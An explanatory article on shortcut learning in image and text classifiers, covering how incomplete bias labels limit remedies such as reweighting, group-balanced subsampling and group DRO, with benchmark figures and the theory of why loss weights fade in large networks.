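# Removing shortcuts by changing the training data, and the limits set by incomplete bias labels

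## What is a shortcut, and which bias labels can be missing?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on a model's training data but relies on a feature irrelevant to the task. Image classifiers, language systems and medical software all learn such rules, and the problem often goes unnoticed until someone runs the model on data from another source. Some remedies change the training data so that the irrelevant feature no longer predicts the right answer. Most of these need a bias label for every training example, which records the value of the irrelevant feature. Bias labels are often incomplete, and it is much less clear how well the remedies work when some are missing.

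*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes how a model trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from chest X-rays can learn a shortcut. Popular X-ray collections often contain images taken after treatment, when the patient already has a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is visible on the X-ray. Because the drain and the diagnosis occur together in the data, the model can learn to use the drain as a sign of disease. It will then do well on more images from the same collection but worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

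Researchers mostly use the example of a model that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of woods, so the background predicts the class fairly well. The bird itself (its bill, feet and plumage) is the core feature, which determines the right answer and stays predictive when the photographs come from somewhere else. The background is a bias attribute, a property that correlates with the class in training but should not decide the prediction. A bias label is an annotation that records the background of one photograph.

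*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of a shortcut. Some of the features in the input are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the answer and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut occurs when the model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. (Among other names, the problem is called "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human speech but relied on the questioners' faces.) Which features are shortcuts depends on the intended task. If someone wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut. Someone who knows the purpose therefore has to specify which features are shortcuts, because the data alone cannot settle it.

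Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how the data was collected, such as when every waterbird picture in a dataset has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water. The correlation between chest drains and collapsed lungs seems closer to the first kind, because doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs.

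The bird is in the picture too, and a model could in principle rely on it alone. Nothing in ordinary training requires that. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits the model $f$ that has the lowest average loss over the training set as it is,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its class and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong answers. The formula contains images and classes, and no statement of what makes a waterbird a waterbird. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, or less noisy, ERM tends to end up with the background.

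To check for this, researchers divide the data into groups, each containing all examples with the same class and the same value of the bias attribute. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are bias-aligned, because the background predicts the right class. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are bias-conflicting, and a model that relies on the background misclassifies them. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

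A model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, on the bird task with ERM. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On a second task, telling blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy did not reveal the gap either, since the same models classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly.

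Those figures are from 2019, and better tuning has since narrowed the gap. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 85.5% and 79.7% on the same two tasks. They tried many settings and kept the one that did best on the worst group of a validation set. This tuning still required bias labels for the validation set, to identify its worst group.

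### Three benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues built the bird dataset, Waterbirds, from two older collections. They cut each bird out of its photograph using an outline supplied with the data, and labeled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and all others as landbirds. Then they pasted each bird onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, both backgrounds are equally common within each class, so there are enough examples of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

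In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the class is hair colour (blond or not) and the bias attribute is gender. The link between them was not deliberately built into the dataset.

UrbanCars has two bias attributes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced it in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) because most earlier benchmarks, including Waterbirds, contain a single shortcut. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background and another object to the right. The task is to tell urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs. Country backgrounds are forest and field roads, and country objects include cows and horses. Background and object each match the class in 95% of the training images, independently, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of them. Each class has 4,000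 training images, and neither attribute matches in only ten of them.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
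| | Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| UrbanCars (each class) | Background and object match | 3,610 | 90.25% |
| | Only the object matches | 190 | 4.75% |
| | Only the background matches | 190 | 4.75% |
| | Neither matches | 10 | 0.25% |

The counts for Waterbirds and CelebA come from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. They swapped the bird and background names in their Waterbirds rows, so the table above follows Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset and identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land.

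These counts help explain how one model can score 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group in the average by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a model could get 40% of them wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports that large networks had the highest test error on the smallest groups, waterbirds on land and blond men. The networks had been trained with extra weight on those groups and had fitted every training image in them.

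CelebA is imbalanced in a different way from the other two. Its non-blond class is split almost evenly between women and men, but its blond class is 94% women. Being a man therefore strongly predicts "not blond" (98% of men), while being a woman is a much weaker predictor of hair color (24% of women are blond). A model that relies on gender will mostly fail on blond men.

For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found worst-group accuracy too blunt, since it only reflects the groups in which background and object both mismatch. They start from in-distribution accuracy, the average over groups weighted by their frequency in training, and measure how far accuracy falls below it in three cases:

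- the background gap, on images where only the background mismatches;
- the co-occurring-object gap, on images where only the object mismatches;
- the combined gap, on images where both do.

Suppose a model relies only on the background and has an in-distribution accuracy of 95%. It gets every image with a mismatched background wrong, so its background gap and combined gap are both 95 points. It is always right when only the object mismatches, so its object gap is zero. For a model that relied only on the object, the background and object gaps would be reversed. Both models would have a worst-group accuracy of zero, so that measure could not distinguish them or show whether a remedy had merely replaced one shortcut with the other.

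### Changing the data or changing the model

Boland and colleagues divide the remedies into data-centric and model-centric ones, as does *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026). Among the data-centric remedies, resampling discards some examples from the larger groups or repeats some from the smaller ones. Reweighting keeps all the examples but makes those from rarer groups count for more. Augmentation adds altered examples, which can target a suspected shortcut, for instance by putting a new background behind the same bird. It can also be untargeted, as in CutMix, which replaces a patch of one training image with a patch from another.

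Model-centric methods leave the training examples unchanged. Some add a penalty to the loss when the bias attribute can be predicted from the network's internal representation. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Others prune parts of a trained network or train it a little further. Reweighting could be counted as either a model-centric method or a change to the data, because counting an example five times in the loss is equivalent, on average, to putting five copies of it in the data. Model-centric methods can still need bias labels. Group DRO, like group-balanced resampling, requires a group label for each training example.

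### How bias labels come to be incomplete

Balancing the groups requires a label for every bias attribute that matters, on every training example. Boland and colleagues consider this requirement a critical limitation of many existing methods, and impractical in medicine. Drains are one of many sources of shortcuts. Models for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, can learn to use ECG cables, and other models have relied on how a hospital acquired the image or on the patient's demographic characteristics. These sources interact and are hard to identify in advance. Hospitals also keep different metadata and label it differently, so even when a source is known, accurate labels across institutions are too expensive for most projects.

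Boland and colleagues had some reason to stress the difficulty, since they were proposing a method that does not need bias labels on the full training set. But Müller and Berens, who mostly use methods that do need such labels, give a similar list of sources, from scanner artefacts to hospital workflows. Their own experiments use bias attributes for which labels were available, such as patient sex in chest X-rays. The three benchmarks above are limited in the same way, because a benchmark can only test for shortcuts that someone has labelled or planted. Published results therefore probably make methods that need labels look better than they are.

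Bias labels can fall short in quite different ways, and a remedy that copes with one kind of gap may not cope with another.

A whole attribute may lack labels. If the annotators of UrbanCars had recorded the background but not the object, the eight groups would merge into four. Each would mix images with matching and mismatching objects, so nobody could use the labels to balance the objects. Such gaps are probably common outside benchmarks. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, assumes that real data normally contain several shortcuts and that any set of corrective edits covers only some of them.

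In other cases, the attribute is known but only some of the examples are labelled for it. For instance, only one hospital out of five may have noted the drains, or the labelling budget may have run out after the first thousand images. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that labelling attributes for a whole dataset takes expensive human work.

Labels may also be too coarse. CivilComments is a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, annotated for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religions. Following earlier practice, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained on a version that merges the eight into one yes-or-no label. A comment about Muslims and a comment about men then get the same label, even if one kind of mention is much more strongly correlated with toxicity than the other. Balancing the data on the merged label evens out identity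 mentions overall, but can leave the correlations between individual identities and toxicity in place.

Labels can also be wrong, either because annotators make mistakes or because the recorded attribute is a stand-in for the one that matters. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested a stand-in on CelebA by giving group DRO "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, along with four attributes unrelated to the problem, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. The closely related label recovered most of the benefit in this case, but lipstick tracks gender very well in celebrity portraits, and some other stand-ins probably won't do as well.

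Sometimes researchers know what type of shortcut to expect but have no labels for it. For example, they know that models trained on ImageNet, a very widely used image collection, rely on texture and background, but the images are not labeled for either. They can still use a targeted augmentation that swaps the background of any image, because this does not require knowing the original background. However, they cannot balance the groups without knowing which group each image belongs to.

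The last possibility is that nobody knows the shortcut exists, so nobody can label it. Li and colleagues discovered one such shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Models had learned to treat a watermark as a sign of a carton. When they laid a similar watermark over the test images, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

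In general, no algorithm can find such shortcuts from the images and classes alone. Alavi, drawing on earlier theoretical work, notes that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will stay reliable. For example, if every waterbird in a dataset stood on water, the data would fit equally well whether the bird or the background determined the label. Li and colleagues accept the same limit and design their remedy for shortcuts whose number and type someone has already specified. Methods that guess the missing bias labels, called pseudo-labels once guessed, need an outside assumption. A common one is that a briefly trained model will have learned the shortcut and little else, so the examples it gets wrong are mostly the bias-conflicting ones.

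## How do resampling and reweighting remove a known correlation?

Suppose every Waterbirds training image has a correct bias label for its background. The correlation between bird and background depends only on how many images fall into each of the four combinations of the two. Changing how much each combination counts in training can remove the correlation without changing the images.

### Where the weights come from

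The underlying method is older than the worry about shortcuts. Suppose the training examples follow a distribution $p$, but the model should do well on another distribution $q$. Multiplying each example's loss by the ratio $q/p$ corrects for the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

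Importance weighting counts an example double if it is twice as common under $q$ as under $p$. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied it to cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the population. With a large sample, the density ratio $q/p$ is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth, while equal weights are best if the model is correctly specified. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to fit some stretches better than others, and the weights determine which. A model flexible enough to follow the whole curve doesn't have this trade-off, which may help explain why reweighting and discarding data can give different results in large networks.

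Kimura and Hino (2024) write in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that the full ratio gives unbiased estimates but is numerically unstable when the sample is small. One remedy is to raise the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which makes the weights less extreme but introduces some bias.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, used similar weights for fairness, which they called "reweighing". They wanted classifiers whose predictions do not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex. Deleting the attribute often fails because a classifier can infer it from correlated attributes. For photographs, deletion is not an option, since the background is not a separate column. They also tried changing some of the class labels, but considered this rather intrusive, and reweighing avoids it.

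Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women were successful. If sex and outcome were independent, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. By the same calculation, unsuccessful women get 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. With these weights, the two successful women count as three people, and so do the four successful men, which makes the success rate 60% for both sexes.

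Kamiran and Calders were mainly thinking of historical decisions that were themselves unfair. The same arithmetic applies to Waterbirds, where the class labels are right and only the mix of examples is misleading.

### Two formulas, worked on Waterbirds

Write $y$ for the class and $a$ for the bias attribute. The weight that makes them independent is

$$w_{\text{ind}}(y,a)=\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)},$$

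where the numerator is the share a group would have under independence and the denominator is its actual share. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define joint balancing as multiplying the training distribution by this weight. The other common choice is one over the group's share,

$$w_{\text{eq}}(y,a)=\frac{1}{k\,P(y,a)},$$

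where $k$ is the number of groups. Dividing by $k$ only keeps the average weight at 1.

The independence weights give each background the same share of every class, and leave the overall share of each class and each background unchanged. The equal-group weights give every group the same total weight. This also makes class and background independent, but it changes their overall shares, so that each class and each background gets half the total weight. Both are importance weights for a target distribution that changes the proportions of the groups but not the distribution of images within each group.

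In the Waterbirds training set, 1,113 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. If bird type and background were independent, 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 ≈ 825 images would show waterbirds on land. Only 56 do, so each of those images gets a weight of 825/56 ≈ 14.7.

| Group | Images | Independence weight | Weighted count | Equal-group weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
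| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 | 0.34 | 1,199 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 | 6.52 | 1,199 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 | 1.13 | 1,199 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 | 21.41 | 1,199 |

Before weighting, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. With the independence weights, both shares become 74.1% (2,729/3,682 and 825/1,113). Waterbirds then make up 23.2% of the weight on land images and on water images alike, so the background no longer helps to predict the class.

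Independence weighting cuts the weight of waterbirds on water to about a quarter of its original value, because there are far more of them than there would be if bird type and background were independent. Equal-group weighting raises their weight slightly, because they make up a little less than a quarter of the data.

Which formula is better depends on the goal. For equalized odds, a fairness criterion that requires the same error rates for every value of the attribute, *FairBalance* (2021) proves that oversampling to equal group sizes brings one measure of the difference in error rates to zero on the training data. Reweighing guarantees this only if the classes are already the same size, but it preserves the real class frequencies, which matters if the model's probabilities need to be accurate.

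Balancing the classes alone does not remove the correlation. One way to see this is through the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a bird is a landbird on the two backgrounds. In Waterbirds it is

$$\frac{3{,}498/56}{184/1{,}057}\approx 359,$$

and under independence it would be 1. Giving waterbirds more weight multiplies the 56 and the 1,057 by the same number, which cancels. The odds ratio stays at 359, and 95% of the birds in each class still have the matching background. Balancing only the backgrounds fails for the same reason. Schrouff and colleagues likewise note that making either variable uniform does not make the two independent. Softened weights only go part of the way: with $\lambda = 1/2$, the independence weights would reduce the odds ratio to the square root of 359, about 19.

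### What the weights cost

A reweighted dataset still has 4,795 images, but it is less informative than 4,795 equally weighted ones, because a few images dominate. The effective sample size puts a number on this. If independent measurements each have variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ measurements has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

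$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The independence weights sum to 4,795 and their squares to about 19,300, so the effective sample size is about 1,190. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 63% of the sum of squares. Equal-group weights reduce the effective sample size further, to about 650.

Subsampling keeps 56 images from each group, or 224 in total. They all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is also 224. By this measure, reweighting to equal groups retains almost three times as much information as subsampling. The advantage for training may be smaller, because the formula describes how precisely one can estimate an average, not how well a network learns. Reweighting also adds no new images of waterbirds on land, so the model still has only 56 images from which to learn about that group.

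Reweighting has another drawback if the attribute carries useful information. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated this case using Kamiran and Calders's weights. Each dataset had 10,000 people in two subpopulations, and the task was to predict an event such as a disease. In one condition, the event occurred in 13.5% of the smaller subpopulation, which made up 20% of the people, and in 10% of the larger one. The labels were accurate and the difference was real, so subpopulation membership was legitimate evidence about risk.

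Across 3,000 repetitions with logistic regression, reweighting narrowed the gap in miss rates between the subpopulations from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three-quarters of the improvement came from a rise in the smaller subpopulation's miss rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or roughly 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so someone checking only accuracy would not have noticed this increase. The smaller subpopulation's miss rate also rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points with five other types of classifier, including a small neural network.

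Ionescu and colleagues trace this to a simple shift. In a correctly specified logistic regression that receives the attribute as an input, the weights change the predicted log-odds by

$$\operatorname{logit}P(y)-\operatorname{logit}P(y\mid a),$$

which moves each subpopulation towards the overall rate. The overall rate lies closer to that of the larger subpopulation, so the smaller one moves further. For Waterbirds, the same expression would divide the odds of "waterbird" by about 19 for every picture with water and multiply them by about 19 for every picture with land. That is the intended effect, because the background should not count. The weights remove whatever the attribute contributes to the prediction, so they are only as good as the judgement that it should contribute nothing.

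### Three ways to apply the weights

The most direct method is to multiply each example's loss by its weight. Training then minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. With equal-group weights, one waterbird on land has the same weight as about 62 landbirds on land.

Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling for learning algorithms that cannot use weights. It repeats examples from the rarer groups and removes examples from the larger ones. In their illustration, four groups with 8, 12, 12 and 8 examples all end up with 10. The simplest version picks the examples to repeat or remove at random. Another trains a model to rank the examples, then repeats or removes those closest to the boundary between the classes, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have affected borderline cases.

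Neural networks train on small batches of examples, so it is easy to resample continuously. The program draws each example with a probability proportional to its weight, so every batch is balanced on average. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues implement reweighting this way. They point out that drawing with replacement resembles subsampling if training is short. For instance, in 4,795 draws from Waterbirds that give each group an equal chance, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while about 71% of the landbirds on land never appear. With longer training, the model eventually sees nearly all of these landbirds.

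Subsampling selects the training examples once, before training. It keeps every example from the smallest group and the same number of randomly chosen examples from each other group, and training never uses the rest. To reproduce the independent mixture instead of equal groups, subsampling would keep about 325 Waterbirds images, including all 56 waterbirds on land but only about 20 waterbirds on water.

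### Group DRO: weights that change during training

All of these weights depend on group sizes, and group size is only a rough guide to difficulty. A small group can be easy and a large one hard. Group DRO adjusts the weights to the model's current mistakes. Sagawa and colleagues consider every possible mixture of the training groups and look for the model with the lowest loss on the worst mixture:

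$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)=\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}L_g(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, and the $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is largest when the mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

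The algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and updates the model on all groups using these weights, because training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable. If waterbirds on land become easy to classify, their influence declines, whereas fixed weights that balance the groups would keep counting each of them 21 times.

Low loss on a small training group does not guarantee low loss on new examples from it. In one group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times larger for a group of 56 than for one of 3,498, so training gives the small group more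 weight.

In 2019, group DRO with early stopping reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Its average accuracy was one to three points lower than that of ordinary training stopped at the same point. Without early stopping or unusually strong regularisation, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training, because the network had already fitted every group's training images.

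### The 2021 comparison

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested whether these more elaborate methods were better than simple balancing. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The bias attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", which is much more common in contradictions.

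For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) and trained five times with each. As with ordinary training, they chose the best combination for every method using a validation set with bias labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracies on the test set, in percent.

| Method | Bias labels in training? | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
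|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, and group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation for group DRO on Waterbirds was 3.4 points) and are not statistically significant. So the larger effective sample size of reweighting brought no visible benefit. Subsampling was also much faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass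 through the training data, compared with 33 for group reweighting and 39 for group DRO.

Class reweighting did better than ordinary training on average, even though it leaves the odds ratio unchanged. On CelebA, at least, the improvement probably comes from giving more weight to the rarest group, blond men. They belong to the rarer class, so balancing the classes makes each blond man count 5.7 times as much relative to each non-blond man.

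Class subsampling did worst. On Waterbirds, it cuts the second-smallest group, landbirds on water, from 184 images to about 56, and leaves the model less than half the original data to learn from. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random discarding may remove all or most of the worst group, but that cannot explain the Waterbirds result, because the smallest group there belongs to the smaller class and loses no images.

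On MultiNLI, group DRO was 8.4 points ahead of the next-best method. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this is because the shortcut is mild. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so the model has to learn other features to do well on the rest. Removing the correlation completely therefore helps little, and group subsampling still discards over 95% of the data. Group DRO can put moderate extra weight on the groups where the model does worst without weighting all groups equally.

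This explanation is plausible but untested. Subsampling discards a similar share of Waterbirds and does very well there, so the amount of discarded data cannot be the only factor. The task may also matter. A network already trained on ImageNet can feasibly learn to recognise a bird from 224 examples, while judging whether one sentence contradicts another probably takes more varied examples.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

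Researchers still use these methods as baselines, usually in papers that propose a new method. *SAGE* (2026) compares group DRO with last-layer retraining, which refits only the final classification layer of a trained network on a small group-balanced set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 89.9% for group DRO and 92.9% for last-layer retraining, and on CelebA it is 88.9% and 88.3%. The group DRO figures are two to three points higher than those of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. Last-layer retraining is a form of group balancing, so simple balancing still performs well on these two benchmarks.

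*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) claims higher worst-group accuracy than its baselines on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other image datasets. Its main comparison includes only methods that use group labels in both training and validation, and it selects every model by worst-group accuracy. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the results apply to people who have group labels for both training and validation data.

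Balancing looks weaker when data is scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods on small training sets with a very strong shortcut and validation data that has the same bias. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It alters images until the model changes its answer, has a human expert or a reliable model check whether the class has really changed, and adds the images to the training set if their class has not changed. The ranking needs independent confirmation because Bender helped develop this method and the study applied group DRO to an already biased model instead of using it from the start.

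As Delzer and Bender note, the smallest group limits the size of a group-balanced set, and each added bias attribute divides the data into smaller groups. UrbanCars has 8,000 training images, but its smallest groups have ten each, so balancing all eight groups by subsampling would leave 80 images. Reweighting would keep all the images but count each of the rarest ones 100 times. If a group has no examples, both weight formulas divide by zero and oversampling has nothing to repeat. Counterfactual knowledge distillation can still work, because it creates the missing examples.

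## Why can reweighting fail in a large network where discarding data works?

Reweighting and subsampling can both give every group equal influence on training, and they did about equally well in the carefully tuned comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. But if a large network trains until it fits every training image, the two methods can produce very different models, and the reweighted model may be no better than one trained without balancing.

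### The effect of the weights fades during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. In each run they reduced the weight of one class by a factor of up to 256, then trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, for most of the weights they tried, that number was indistinguishable from the number without weighting.

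Networks trained with different weightings also mostly agreed about individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image. Single networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because a vote of nine networks varies less than a single network's prediction. Still, very large changes in the weighting seem to have affected predictions about as little as a change of random starting point.

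Discarding data had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some images of one class, the trained network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.

Byrd and Lipton also tried three common additions to training. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored some of the weights' effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. A residual network with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but the same network without it did not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no difference. Byrd and Lipton considered the L2 result awkward for practitioners, because the effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody knows what strength will produce the intended effect.

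These experiments weighted whole classes and did not involve a shortcut. They show that weights can lose their effect, but not that the resulting model will rely on the wrong feature.

### Why the weights stop mattering

The simplest case is a linear classifier with parameters $\theta$, which computes a score $\theta\cdot x$ for an input $x$ and predicts class $y=+1$ if the score is positive and $y=-1$ if it is negative. The product $y\,\theta\cdot x$ is positive when the prediction is right. For a confidently correct prediction, the usual logistic loss is close to $e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x}$, which shrinks as the product grows but never reaches zero.

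Now suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some $\theta$ classifies every example correctly. Training can then always lower the loss further by making $\theta$ longer, even though this changes no predictions. Let $r$ be the length of $\theta$, and let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$, which is the value of $y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$ when $\theta$ is scaled to length 1. The weighted loss is roughly

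$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{-r m_i}=\sum_i \exp\!\left[-r\left(m_i-\frac{\ln w_i}{r}\right)\right].$$

A weight therefore has the same effect as changing the margin by $\ln w_i/r$. With equal-group weights, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, which is equivalent to a margin difference of $\ln 62/r\approx 4.1/r$. That is 0.41 when $r$ is 10 and 0.004 when $r$ is 1,000. As $r$ grows, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum, whatever their weights. Training eventually maximises the smallest margin, so it converges to the same classifier, called the maximum-margin classifier, with or without weights.

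The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the closest examples of the two classes lie, not on how much weight each one has. Suppose a single number describes each bird, with landbirds between 0 and 4 and waterbirds between 6 and 10. The boundary is at 5, and it stays there if every waterbird counts 62 times. But if discarding landbirds leaves the highest one at 2, the boundary moves to 4.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how fast this happens. For a linear classifier on separable data, they proved that the distance between the direction of $\theta$ after $t$ training steps and the maximum-margin direction $\theta^*$ is at most of the order of

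$$\frac{\ln n+D(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\,\ln t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin. The term $D(p^*\|w)$ measures how much the weights differ from $p^*$, which is each example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary. This share is largest for the examples closest to the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how quickly training approaches the limit but not the limit itself.

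Convergence to this limit can be very slow. The bound is inversely proportional to the logarithm of $t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. If training stops early, or if strong regularisation keeps $\theta$ short, the model never gets close to the limit and the example weights still matter. They also matter permanently if the data are not separable, because fitting some examples better then means fitting others worse. Dropout does not stop $\theta$ from growing, which fits Byrd and Lipton's results.

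For neural networks, Xu and colleagues proved a weaker result, that the size of the margin approaches the same maximum however the training examples are weighted. The proof assumes very weak regularisation and a network without bias terms (the constants usually added at each layer), and their illustrative experiments used a network with only five hidden units. The result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive for large networks.

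### Large models can do worse on the rare groups

The maximum-margin classifier does not necessarily use the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined when it does, starting with experiments on models of different sizes. They trained a ten-layer residual network on CelebA with equal-group weights, varying its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. Wider networks fitted every training example, but their worst-group test error rose to over 60%, even as their average error fell.

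The pattern was similar on Waterbirds with a simpler model, a logistic regression on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. With 90 random features, the worst-group error was 26.6%. Models large enough to fit the training set had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, about the same as the 44% with ordinary training. So starting from pretrained features did not prevent the failure.

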